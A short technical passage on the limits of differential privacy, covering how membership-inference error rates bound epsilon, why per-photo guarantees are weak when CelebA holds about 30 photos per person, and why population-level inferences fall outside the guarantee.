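If an attack finds 1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate and δ is 0, ε must be at least 2.3. A program with a guarantee of ε = 1 is therefore faulty, provided that the tester has measured both rates precisely enough. In this kind of test, the tester should use the best data available, because the guarantee covers every attacker, including unrealistic ones.

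Differential privacy normally protects a single record, but the owner may hold several records about one person. The private CelebA data contain about 30 photographs of each person. If ε is 1 for each photograph, removing all 30 could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to e³⁰, so the guarantee gives that person no meaningful protection. The owner could treat all photographs of one person as a single record, but the model would then have trouble learning to recognise that person. This may help explain why, as Liu and Chen report, earlier work found differential privacy ineffective against model inversion unless it made the model much less useful.

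Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the population, which barely depend on any single record. The correlation attack, for example, still works against models trained with it. The EDPB's draft makes a similar distinction. It suggests checking whether someone can make the same inference from data produced without the person's record. If so, the inference is about the population and doesn't count against the data's anonymity.
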